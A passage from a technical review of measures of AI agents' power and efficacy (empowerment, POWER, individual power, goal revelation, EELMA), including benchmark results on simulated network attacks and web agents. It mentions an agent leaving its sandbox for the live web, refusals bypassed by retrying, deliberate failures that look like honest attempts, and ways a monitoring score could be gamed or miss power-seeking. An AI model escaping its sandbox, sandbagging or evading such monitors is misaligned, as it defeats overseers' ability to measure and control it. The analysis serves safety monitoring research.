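Turner and colleagues also point out that empowerment does not measure control over what happens before the final state. Suppose two agents each set a shop's price, high or low, for today and tomorrow. Tomorrow's price then stays for good. One agent has to keep today's price tomorrow, and the other can choose again. At every horizon, each agent can bring about two prices, so each has one bit of empowerment. But if the owner wants a low price today and a high one tomorrow, only the agent that can choose again can do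 this.

Both objections apply to the usual definition, which covers only the last moment, but have less force against the general idea. Turner and colleagues themselves suggest measuring the capacity between the agent's actions and the whole series of states that follows. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted in 2005 that the sequence of all sensor readings could replace the final one. With this change, the agent with two choices in the price example has 2 bits of empowerment and the other still has 1.

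This repair has its own problems. In a deterministic world, the repaired measure counts possible histories instead of possible endings. Over ten steps, Drafter has 4¹⁰ histories, while Payer has only eleven, because it can transfer the money at any of the ten steps or never. The totals grow with the horizon, and Payer scores higher for being able to choose when to transfer the money, whether or not the timing matters to anyone.

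Turner and colleagues' suggestion avoids the endless growth because it counts only stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Payer has two such policies, since it can either keep the money at every step or transfer it at once. With stationary policies, Drafter can produce 49 different histories, such as staying at version A or alternating between A and C.

| Deployment | Final state after ten steps | Ten-step history | History under stationary policies |
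|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drafter | 2 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Payer | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Logger | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |

The values in the last column stop changing by the fourth step, so any horizon of four or more steps gives the same values. The deployments rank in the same order in every column, with Drafter well ahead and Payer tied with Logger.

### Empowerment and POWER compared

When an agent can move to any of n states in one step and stay there, its POWER with independent uniform rewards is n/(n + 1) and its empowerment is log₂ n. Both rise with n, so they rank such agents identically, but their scales differ. As n goes from 2 to 1,441, POWER rises from 0.67 to just under 1, while empowerment rises from 1 bit to 10.5. An agent with both Drafter's and Payer's tools can reach eight combinations, and its empowerment is the sum of theirs, 2 + 1 = 3 bits. Its POWER is 8/9, which has no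 such simple relation to their POWER values of 4/5 and 2/3.

The rankings can differ once chance is involved. In one of Tarsney's two positions the agent can rule out one of four outcomes, and in the other it can favour one of them. Both have the same average best value under uniform rewards, but their capacities are 0.415 and 0.208 bits, so ruling an outcome out gives exactly twice as much empowerment. Yet an agent that wants only one of the four outcomes does better in the position where it can favour one. Empowerment is therefore not neutral between goals, even though it is defined without them, and later work has had to prove bounds to connect it with the chance of attaining any particular goal.

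The two measures also treat skill differently. Klyubin and colleagues describe their method as removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell that is left. The Drafter that reliably installs the worst version therefore keeps its full 2 bits of empowerment, whereas suboptimal POWER gives it only 1/5. This is a point in favour of empowerment, but a Drafter that picks versions at random also has 2 bits, as does one that never changes the draft. Telling these agents apart requires looking at the actions they take, as researchers have begun to do with the transcripts of language-model agents.

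## The probability of attaining goals

Empowerment is the same for a skilled Drafter and one that picks versions at random. A direct way to distinguish them is to give each a goal and count how often it succeeds. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) builds a measure on this idea, called individual power. It takes each goal in a family of possible goals, estimates the probability that someone would attain it if they pursued it, and combines these probabilities into one number.

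Heitzig and Potham devised the measure of individual power for people. They used it to design an objective for an AI system that protects and extends human power without guessing what any particular person wants. They do not propose using it to measure an AI agent's efficacy. The formulas can be applied with the agent in the human's place, but some of the reasons for them no longer hold.

### From capability to individual power

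A goal here is a set of states, for example all the states in which the money has gone. The agent's capability for a goal, C, follows from a recursion:

C(s) = 1, if the goal holds in state s

C(s) = 0, if s is a final state and the goal does not hold

C(s) = γ · E[ C(next state) ], otherwise

E averages over the outcomes of the agent pursuing that goal as it actually would. Suppose Payer's transfer tool fails half the time and γ is 0.9. If the agent retries after every failure, its capability C for transferring the money satisfies C = 0.9 × (1/2 + C/2), so C is about 0.82. If it gives up after one attempt, its capability is 0.45, even though it has the same tool and permissions.

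Capability is close to the discounted reachability of Krakovna and colleagues, but a set of states replaces the single target and the agent's real behaviour replaces the best policy. Individual power then adds up the capabilities over the family of goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is above 1. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms, three of which matter most here. Neutrality means that power depends only on the list of capabilities, not on which goals they belong to. Indifference to unreachable goals means that adding a goal the agent has no chance of attaining doesn't change its power. Reliability means that power rises when some capability moves from a goal the agent is less likely to attain to one it is more likely to attain.

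Neutrality and indifference to unreachable goals, together with continuity and independence conditions, make power depend on the sum of a function applied to each capability. Reliability makes that function curve upwards. Heitzig and Potham also require that discounting all capabilities equally never changes which of two positions ranks higher, so the function must raise C to a fixed exponent. They take the logarithm of the sum so that power over two unconnected situations equals the power over one plus the power over the other. The capability for attaining one goal in each situation is the product of the two capabilities, so the sums multiply and their logarithms add.

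*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, illustrates reliability by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With an exponent of 2, the certain outcomes give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The coin tosses make each of four outcomes attainable with probability 1/2, so they give log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

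The axioms do not fix the exponent ζ. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2 because of how it treats pure chance. An agent that can secure any of k goals has log₂ k bits. If one of the k is instead reached at random whatever the agent does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) · log₂ k. They want this to be the negative of the value for full control, which requires ζ = 2. This exponent also has a simple interpretation, since without discounting, C² is the probability that two independent attempts at a goal both succeed.

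With each end state as a goal, an exponent of 2 and no discounting, the four deployments score as follows:

| Deployment | Goals | Never fails | Succeeds 90% of the time | Succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drafter | 4 | 2 | 1.70 | 0 |
| Payer | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | −1 |
| Logger | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | −1 |

Competence now affects the score. Halving Drafter's success rate costs it 2 bits, as much as cutting the number of goals it can surely attain from four to one. (Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to satisfy some goal, which rules out negative scores. Their one-step examples drop this condition, as the table does.)

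### What the score says about an agent

Reader's score of 0 seems right by itself but wrong next to the other scores in the table. A Payer that flips a coin gives the money away half the time, yet it scores −1, lower than a program that can only read files. A Payer that always does the opposite of its goal has a capability of 0 for both goals, so its individual power is minus infinity. Suboptimal POWER has the same fault in a less extreme form. The fault matters less when measuring people's power, since power that never gets them what they want may well be worthless to them.

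Neutrality also gives Payer and Logger equal scores as long as every end state is a goal. If the family of goals contains only "money kept" and "money transferred", Payer has 1 bit and Logger has 0, because Logger leaves the money where it is. Recording the minute of the transfer in the model then makes no difference, because one goal can cover all 1,440 states in which the money has gone. Someone still has to choose the goals, which play the role that weights or a reward distribution played in the earlier measures.

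Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variants than others and that this can distort the score. They suggest making every state a goal instead, which removes the need to choose goals, but finer descriptions of the states then inflate the score again. They had already warned in their 2025 paper that single-state goals would not behave well when someone refines the model.

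The family can even decide which of two positions scores higher. Take Tarsney's pair, in which an agent can either rule out one of four outcomes or raise one outcome's chance to 1/2:

| Family of goals | Rule one outcome out | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Get a particular outcome | −1.17 | 0 |
| Avoid a particular outcome | 2 | 1.47 |

Empowerment always ranks ruling out above favouring. Individual power agrees only if the goals are things to avoid.

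Individual power can also fall when an agent gains options. Heitzig and Potham model a person choosing from a menu, where the right item has a weight of e^β and each wrong item has a weight of 1. At β = 3, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the right item as any given wrong one. If each item attains a different goal, individual power is 1.6 bits for a menu of 4 items, peaks at 2.4 bits for 19, and falls to 1.5 bits for 100. The same could happen to a language model with a long list of tools. But if the model's skill at the old goals is held constant, as the test for new tools requires, a new attainable goal always adds to the sum.

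### What a run reveals about the goal

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect individual power with empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between the agent's goal and the series of states that follows, so it measures how much someone who watches what happens learns about what the agent was trying to do. They prove that

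floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to states ≤ empowerment

The floor is a number computed from individual power. Individual power itself has no place in the chain and can exceed empowerment.

Suppose Drafter gets one of its four goals at random, installs the right version 90% of the time and otherwise installs one of the other three at random. An observer guesses that the goal was whichever version is now in place. Individual power guarantees that such guesses are right at least 2^I/N of the time, where N is the number of goals. Here that is 3.24/4 = 0.81, which is below the true 0.9 because the exponent shrinks every capability. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can remain who usually guesses right. With c for the guaranteed share and h for the entropy of a yes-or-no event, it gives

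floor = log₂ N − h(1 − c) − (1 − c) · log₂(N − 1)

For Drafter this is 2 − 0.70 − 0.30 = 1.00 bit. If c is no better than a random guess, the lower bound is zero.

| Quantity | Drafter, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| Floor | 1.00 |
| Goal revelation | 1.37 |
| Information from actions to states | 2 |
| Empowerment | 2 |

Revelation cannot exceed the information that the actions carry, because the goal affects the world only through what the agent does. Drafter's actions carry more information than its goal explains, because the version in place also reflects its random slips. Empowerment is at least as large as both quantities because it is the maximum over every way of behaving, including the agent's actual behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broad version of empowerment that lets the agent react as it goes and counts the whole series of states.

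None of these inequalities works in reverse. In their example of influence that no goal concerns, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. A robot can make the doors respond and freeze a board of seven switches, or it can free the switches and block the doors:

| What responds | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Capability for each room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
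| The doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches free, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each of three steps (flip one of seven switches, or wait), so 8³ = 512 different runs are possible. With the doors free, only 13 runs are possible, since the person can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps or stay outside. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose to free the switches and leave every goal out of reach. The gap between the two counts grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

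An observer may also be able to infer an agent's goal when the agent never attains it. Suppose an agent attains each of two goals 90% of the time, and the remaining runs end in a failure that looks the same for both. Revelation is then 0.9 bits. If the outcomes are swapped, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal. However, both capabilities drop to 0, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0. Someone using the interface has lost all power, but the unchanged revelation is still useful for judging an AI agent's efficacy, because it distinguishes an agent that reliably does the wrong thing from one that does nothing.

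Both examples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. In every state, the agent had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a goal, and the agent always took the action most likely to attain its goal. The chain held in all 50,000 states.

| Quantity | Average, in bits |
|---|---|
| Individual power, with an exponent of 1 | 1.228 |
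| Empowerment | 0.585 |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 |
| Floor | 0.274 |

Identifying one of five goals takes 2.32 bits, so most of the information about the goal stayed hidden. Noise in the outcomes accounted for 1.687 bits of the missing information. Another 0.138 bits came from states in which two goals required the same action and so could not be told apart.

The best of the 50 states often differed between measures. It was the same under empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of environments, and under revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.58 between empowerment and the floor, so about four in five pairs of states were in the same order under both. The floor rises with individual power in these environments, so the same figure applies to empowerment and individual power. The setting favours agreement because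 it has no irrelevant switches or swapped wiring. Agreement fell as the number of goals and actions grew.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude did the derivations and wrote the code, and that they used other AI instances to look for errors. The proofs are short applications of known theorems, so readers can check them fairly easily.

### Two rates from a log

Capabilities are hypothetical, because they concern goals the agent may never have had. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore add a second lower bound on revelation that needs only two rates from records of past runs. The hit rate, p, is how often a run satisfies the goal the agent was pursuing. (They call it "efficacy", in a much narrower sense than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.) The chance rate, q, is the average share of all goals in the family that a run satisfies, intended or not. The bound is

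p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the Drafter that is right 90% of the time, p is 0.9 and q is 0.25, so the bound is 1.37 bits. In this case, the bound equals the revelation exactly.

Individual power counts goals that would come true without the agent, and the comparison with chance corrects this. If Reader is again in a room with a clock, and the 24 goals are that the clock shows each hour at some point today, all of them come true without Reader. Its undiscounted individual power is still log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, but p and q are both 1, so the bound is 0. For the Payer that always does the opposite, p = 0 and q = 1/2, so the bound is 1 bit, whereas its individual power is minus infinity. The bound seems closer to efficacy than individual power does, but it misses the effect of a Payer that transfers the money whatever anyone asks, which has p = q = 1/2 and scores 0.

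### Asking an agent to try

A tester can assign a goal to a language-model agent, whereas estimating a person's capability requires a model of how they would behave if they had that goal. A benchmark task consists of a starting state, an instruction and a check on the result, and the share of attempts that pass the check estimates the agent's undiscounted capability for that goal. Success rates across a set of tasks, which serves as the family of goals, can then be used to estimate the agent's individual power.

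Individual power differs from the usual summary, the average success rate, because adding impossible tasks lowers the average but leaves individual power unchanged, as the axiom on unreachable goals requires. With few attempts, squaring the measured success rate gives too high a value on average. Using the share of pairs of attempts in which both succeeded corrects this. If an agent passes 3 times in 10, both attempts succeeded in 3 of the 45 pairs, which gives 0.067 instead of 0.09.

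The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes success rates for an unusually long task, an attack on a simulated corporate network. The network has about 20 hosts, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours in total, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that attack before.

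Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the probability of success. For 6 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. The Decoder reported earlier results of 3 successes in 10 attempts for the previous version of Mythos Preview and 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The interval for 3 successes runs from 7% to 65%, and the difference between 2 and 3 could easily be luck.

Mythos Preview succeeds twice as often as GPT-5.5 on the 32-step attack, but the exponent of 2 gives it four times as much credit. Over the two attacks, Mythos Preview's individual power is log₂(0.36 + 0.09), or about −1.15 bits, which is lower than Reader's score of zero. Such a score is useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks, but its distance from zero means very little.

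The preference for reliability also looks wrong here. It makes sense for people, who need to be able to count on their options, but someone who wants to break into a network may need only one success. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten. AISI put the cost of a run of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so repeated attempts are affordable. The simulated network has no active defenders, but on a real network a failed attempt might alert them and make the next one less likely to succeed.

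The rates also depend on how much computation the testers allow. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per run and expected the results to keep improving with more. A measured rate therefore reflects what a model can do within a computation limit, much as γ makes a distant goal count for less.

Counting the steps an agent completes gives a finer measure than recording only whether it finishes the task. The average number of steps completed equals the sum of the agent's probabilities of reaching each step, the same sum used in individual power when the exponent is 1 and every step is a goal. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that one cannot tell from such a curve whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Individual power does not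 distinguish between these explanations, but they have different implications for what the model could do on other tasks.

### Goals nobody listed, and refusals

A set of tasks covers only the goals that someone thought of. Every further goal the agent could attain would add to the sum, so if the success rates are accurate, the result is a lower bound for any wider family of goals, but nobody knows how far it is below the true value. For example, if an agent has both Drafter's and Payer's tools but testers examine it only on drafts, it gets 2 bits, and the result doesn't show that it can also move money.

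The bound stops being informative when an agent passes every task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success on the evaluator's own network attack simulations, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Individual power on such a set cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of tasks, and a more capable model would get the same score. The evaluation also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which cannot be inferred from the 100% score alone.

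Refusals lower a measured success rate for a different reason. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined AISI's shorter cyber tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Capability is defined by what happens when the agent pursues the goal, and an agent that refuses isn't pursuing it. Suppose an agent refuses a task half the time and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Counting refusals as failures gives 0.4, which estimates what a user could attain by asking once, while excluding them gives 0.8, which estimates what the agent could attain if it tried. With an exponent of 2, the same difference across a whole set of tasks amounts to 2 bits. Deliberate failures are harder to account for than refusals, because they look like honest attempts.

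## Estimating empowerment from the transcripts of language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) introduce EELMA, a method that estimates an agent's empowerment from records of what it saw, what it did and what it saw later. Unlike a success rate, the estimate doesn't require a list of goals. They describe EELMA as the first method to estimate empowerment for agents that work through text. They want it to complement benchmarks, which are laborious to write and can miss an agent that pursues something outside the test.

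EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which is the information that an agent's actual actions carry about later states. It uses this instead of channel capacity, which is a maximum over everything the agent might have done and so can't be measured directly from a log of what it did.

### Three Payers with different habits

Suppose three Payers have the same reliable transfer tool and differ only in how often they use it. Looking one step ahead, while the money is still there, they score as follows:

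| Habit | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Score of a single transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always transfers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfers half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transfers 1 time in 100 | 1 | 0.08 | 6.6 |

All three agents could take the same actions, but the one that always gives the money away has no effective empowerment because its choice never varies. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calls the one-step version of effective empowerment "on-policy empowerment" and notes that it can never exceed the channel capacity.

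The last column comes from the definition:

effective empowerment = E[ log₂ ( p(later state | state, action) / p(later state | state) ) ]

For the third Payer, the money always leaves after a transfer but leaves only 1 time in 100 overall, so a transfer scores log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. Keeping the money scores 0.01 bits because the money was nearly certain to stay anyway. The average of the two scores, weighted by how often each action happens, is 0.08 bits. The single-action score might be more useful to a monitor than the average, because a rare transfer scores high even though the agent's average is close to zero. But an equally rare line in Logger's log would also score 6.6 bits.

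In the full definition, E averages over the states the agent visits, the actions it takes there and how far ahead the later state lies. The later state is k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, so nearer states get more weight. The formula uses only the current action, whereas Klyubin and colleagues used whole sequences of actions.

Looking several steps ahead makes the measure depend on the agent's skill. Two Drafters might both start at version A, with γ at 0.9. One picks a version at random at every step. Its first action determines the next state, which gives 2 bits, but doesn't affect any later state. A gap of exactly one step has a probability of 0.09, so this Drafter scores 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 bits. The other Drafter is equally likely to receive a request for any of the four versions, installs the right one and leaves it there. Its first action determines every later state, so it scores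 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. Channel capacity is 2 bits for both.

### Two predictors and a subtraction

Nobody can count how often one web page follows another after a given click, because almost every page of text is unique. Two descriptions of the same state may also use different words. EELMA gets around this by training two predictors:

1. Take the current observation, the action and a randomly chosen later observation from a transcript.
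2. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A pretrained language model does most of this, and a small network compresses the result to 32 numbers.
3. Train the first predictor to pick out the true later observation from a batch, given only the current observation. The wrong candidates come from other transcripts.
4. Train the second predictor on the same task, but give it the action as well.
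5. Subtract the first predictor's score for the true observation from the second's, and average over all the examples.

This is called contrastive training. If it works perfectly, each score is the base-2 logarithm of how many times as likely as usual the later observation is. Suppose a payment confirmation is 4 times as likely as usual after a checkout page, and 32 times as likely when the predictor is also given the action "click pay". The scores are 2 and 5 bits, and the difference of 3 bits is what the click contributed. The overall frequency of confirmations cancels out in the subtraction.

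Training determines each score only up to an unknown amount that depends on the predictor's inputs, because adding the same number to all of a predictor's scores for a given observation leaves its training loss unchanged. The two unknown amounts need not cancel. Song and colleagues write that both vanish as the number of wrong candidates grows, but this seems too optimistic, since adding the same number leaves the loss unchanged however many candidates there are.

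Each predictor's training objective is a lower bound on the information it captures, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a lower bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low. In one Gridworld comparison, EELMA's estimates averaged 0.149 bits, while direct counting gave 0.134. Estimates can even be negative, although the true value can't be. A single unlucky outcome can make a negative contribution, as Belikov points out, but the average over all outcomes of an action can't fall below zero. Song and colleagues attribute negative estimates to small samples and approximation error.

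### Checks against known values

The theory leaves room for error, so EELMA has to be judged by how accurate its estimates are when the right answer is known. Song and colleagues tested it on text versions of two games. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five board with four boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rearranged four disks on three rods, which allow 81 arrangements. They collected 800 runs with random goals and computed reference values by counting how often each action led from one state to another.

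EELMA's ranking of the states agreed well with the reference, with a rank correlation between 0.80 and 0.94. Effective empowerment was very low when fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when the agent had an open route, and higher still when it could push the boxes. Legal moves also scored higher than illegal ones, which change nothing.

They then had a small language model reword every observation. Counting broke down, as one would expect when every sentence is new:

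| Method | Typical error, Gridworld | Typical error, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 bits | 0.158 bits |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.302 bits | 0.438 bits |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.048 bits | 0.127 bits |

The Hanoi result is doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, EELMA's average for the reworded Hanoi states was 0.025 bits, whereas counting on the original states gave 0.295. An average that is off by 0.27 bits is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127, and the appendix describes a substantial degradation. Some of the rewordings were also garbled, including one that described a stack of four disks as "'quadruple', 'third', 'pair', and 'first'".

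Song and colleagues also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate the states directly, and report that it overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25. But they asked for ratings from 0 to 10, and the true averages were well below 1 bit, so the different scales may explain much of the overestimate.

The games also made it possible to change the agent while keeping the board the same. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting (chain of thought) lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in Hanoi. Giving the agent its last three responses instead of none raised effective empowerment in Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4. Larger Qwen2.5 models had more effective empowerment than smaller ones, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 showed no such pattern. Across these variations, agents with more effective empowerment also earned more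 reward. Channel capacity would have stayed the same throughout, because the legal moves never changed.

As Song and colleagues made the boards harder by adding boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below the capacity, and the reward fell too. The gap between effective empowerment and capacity measures how much of the available control an agent leaves unused, and it may be more informative than either alone. But finding the gap requires the capacity, which they could calculate only for the games.

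### Web browsing

The WebArena benchmark tests agents on sandboxed copies of websites, with tasks such as finding the price range of a Canon photo printer. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four of its sites. The table covers only the three OpenAI models, for which they published full figures. It gives effective empowerment in bits, followed by the average reward, in which a success counts for less the more steps it takes.

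| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 / 0.032 | 0.51 / 0.063 | 0.38 / 0.035 |
| Reddit | 0.42 / 0.015 | 0.71 / 0.054 | 0.39 / 0.032 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.36 / 0.046 | 0.46 / 0.069 | 0.36 / 0.060 |
| Shopping | 0.50 / 0.070 | 0.69 / 0.066 | 0.55 / 0.059 |

The paper reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and reward on the first three sites, using the symbol it uses elsewhere for rank correlation. These can't be rank correlations over four models. On GitLab and Reddit, o3 earned more reward than GPT-4o-mini but had less empowerment, and one reversal limits a rank correlation over four models to 0.8. Ordinary correlations over the three models in the table are 0.94, 0.86 and 0.83 for the three sites, which matches the reported range. These values depend almost entirely on GPT-4o, which had the highest empowerment and reward.

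There was no relation on the Shopping tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that those tasks depend on reasoning about prices, so an agent may reach the right pages easily and still give the wrong answer.

The rank correlation across all 16 pairs of a model and a site was only 0.39. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise about 13% of the time. It was still higher than the correlations for simpler statistics, such as the variety of pages visited (0.16) or of actions taken (0.09). Pooling the pairs matters because a measure of efficacy has to be comparable across deployments, and the scores depend a lot on the site. For example, GPT-4o-mini scores higher on Shopping than GPT-4o does on Shopping Admin.

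The empowerment scores also don't follow the number of tasks completed. Across the four sites, o3 completed 99 of its 655 tasks, GPT-4o completed 92 and GPT-4o-mini completed 71. But o3 and GPT-4o-mini both averaged 0.42 bits, while GPT-4o averaged 0.59. Song and colleagues attribute o3's low reward to the extra steps it took. If those steps also lowered its empowerment, the score partly reflects speed.

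Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks but scored about as high on empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test site and browsed the open web, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking, although they also describe it as confusion between the copy of Reddit and the real site, and they say it artificially inflated the score. That objection is fair if the score is meant to predict task success. As a measure of efficacy, the high score seems closer to right, because an agent that can leave its sandbox can reach more of the world.

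### Customer service

On τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers by calling structured tools. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and so did reward. This is weak evidence, because three models would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The models also differed by at most three tasks, with success rates of 28% to 34% (14 to 17 of the 50 tasks).

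In the retail tasks, the order reversed. All three models succeeded on only 3% to 7% of tasks. The smaller ones invented a wide variety of invalid tool calls, each of which produced its own error message. Because the action predicted the later observation (the error message) very well, the mutual information was high even though these calls accomplished nothing.

Song and colleagues treat this as a limit that applies when every model is close to the floor, but the cause seems more general. They define effective empowerment over world states but estimate it from what the agent sees. EELMA therefore has the same fault as the sensor version of empowerment, which gave Reader 3 bits. Embeddings help when two texts describe the same state in different words, but eight files with different contents still look like eight different states. A safety team could avoid the problem by replacing the later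 observation with a record of what changed in the database or account, where such a record exists.

### Logging in

Song and colleagues' description of the project, *EELMA* (2025), had listed a practical system for monitoring power-seeking among the expected results. In another test, they checked whether EELMA could identify the moments when an agent gains access. They changed Shopping Admin so that agents started logged out and had to find the username and password on another page and type them in.

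GPT-4o with a memory of one step managed this in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini with the same memory failed in all 182, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 of its runs. Valid entries by the successful agent averaged 0.268 bits, and invalid ones averaged −0.094. Most of the evidence comes from passwords:

| Entry typed | Valid | Invalid | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458 entries) | 0.170 bits (22 entries) | Yes (p = 0.32) |
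| Password | 0.210 bits (244 entries) | −0.152 bits (265 entries) | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |

(These averages count every entry equally. The two overall figures average within each run first, which makes them less extreme.)

This is the most promising result for safety work because EELMA had no information about the importance of passwords and the benchmark gave no reward for logging in. But the comparison is between averages. Using the scores as an alarm would require knowing how often a single valid entry falls below the threshold and how often an ordinary click rises above it. The agents also weren't gaining unauthorized access. The paper describes the password page as hidden, but the prompt template in its appendix gives the agent the page's address and mentions the credentials there.

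Better agents may also get lower scores. A valid password scores high partly because other attempts at the same page failed. If an agent typed the right password every time, we could predict from the login page alone that the admin panel comes next. Knowing the action would then add nothing, so the score would approach zero, as it does for the Payer that always transfers. An alarm based on this score could therefore become less likely to trigger as agents became more reliable at gaining access.

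### Where the variation comes from

An agent's actions can carry information only if its behaviour varies, and most of the variation in a competent agent's behaviour comes from its instructions. If a Drafter always does what the user asks, and users ask for the four versions equally often, its effective empowerment one step ahead is 2 bits. This falls to 0.63 bits if nine requests in ten are for version C and the rest are spread evenly over the other three, and to 0 if everybody wants C, even though the agent and its tools are the same.

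Song and colleagues call EELMA goal-agnostic because it never uses the goals as inputs. They say that the goals in the prompts serve only to make the agent behave in diverse ways. But this means that the score depends on the prompts as well as the agent. In WebArena, they added goals written by a language model to get enough transcripts, so the results depend on what that model wrote. A company that wanted a low score for its agent could test it on a narrow set of requests.

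Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. They wanted to estimate the maximum, which they call potential empowerment, from recorded data alone. Their method trains a policy with 50 "skills" and adjusts the skills until the states they lead to are as easy to tell apart as possible. They tested it on a simulated ant that can push a ball. In one set of recordings, the ant almost always dribbled the ball when the ball was nearby. When Garg and colleagues kept the trained policy close to the recorded behaviour, the estimates dropped right at the ball, where the ant has the most options. When they loosened the constraint, the estimates peaked there instead.

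They warn that the empowerment of an agent's current policy can be a very weak bound on what the agent could achieve. Their own method might make it possible to estimate capacity from logs, but so far they have applied it only to simulated robots and mazes. It also has to predict the results of behaviour that the logs barely contain, which would be much harder for actions in a web browser than for the movements of a simulated ant.

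Garg and colleagues adapted EELMA to continuous robot movements as one of their four baselines. They don't say which one, but one of the four uses the same pair of predictors as EELMA. That baseline produced a reasonable but noisy map that showed only the coarser trends. They judged the maps by eye because nobody can compute the true values in those environments.

This seems to be the only published use of EELMA by another group, and the original results don't appear to have been replicated on newer language models. Song and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in the games, and the newest model in their study was o3, released in April 2025. No OpenAI model they tested completed more than about 17% of the tasks on any WebArena site, so it is an open question whether the correlation with reward holds for agents that complete most of their tasks.

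### Competence or impact

Song and colleagues' central hypothesis is that effective empowerment is a proxy for an agent's general capability. They support it with a theorem, adapted from earlier work, that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward over many goals. The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states and that the agent chooses actions with higher expected reward more often. The proof also assumes that, in the long run, the distribution of states no longer depends on where the agent started or what it did first. This last assumption is a poor fit for an agent that chooses between two irrevocable payments. Because the theorem gives only a lower bound, an agent with low effective empowerment can still earn a high reward. For example, a Payer that always transfers the money, and always gets requests to do so, earns full reward with an effective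 empowerment of zero.

The experiments give the hypothesis moderate support in the games and weaker support on the web. This evidence is only about competence, because Song and colleagues compared EELMA with reward and with counts of state changes, but not with how much an outcome mattered to anyone. By definition, a Payer and a Logger with the same habits get the same score, so better predictors could not distinguish them.

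In the WebArena table, effective empowerment for all three OpenAI models was lowest on Shopping Admin, where the agent works in a shop's back office, even though an admin can presumably do more damage than a customer. The scores may be low because they reflect what the agents had to do there rather than what they could have done. If an agent only looks up sales figures, its transcript doesn't show that it could also have changed prices. A test of whether the score reflects impact would have to hold the model and the variety of its requests fixed, change only the stakes, and check whether the score changed.

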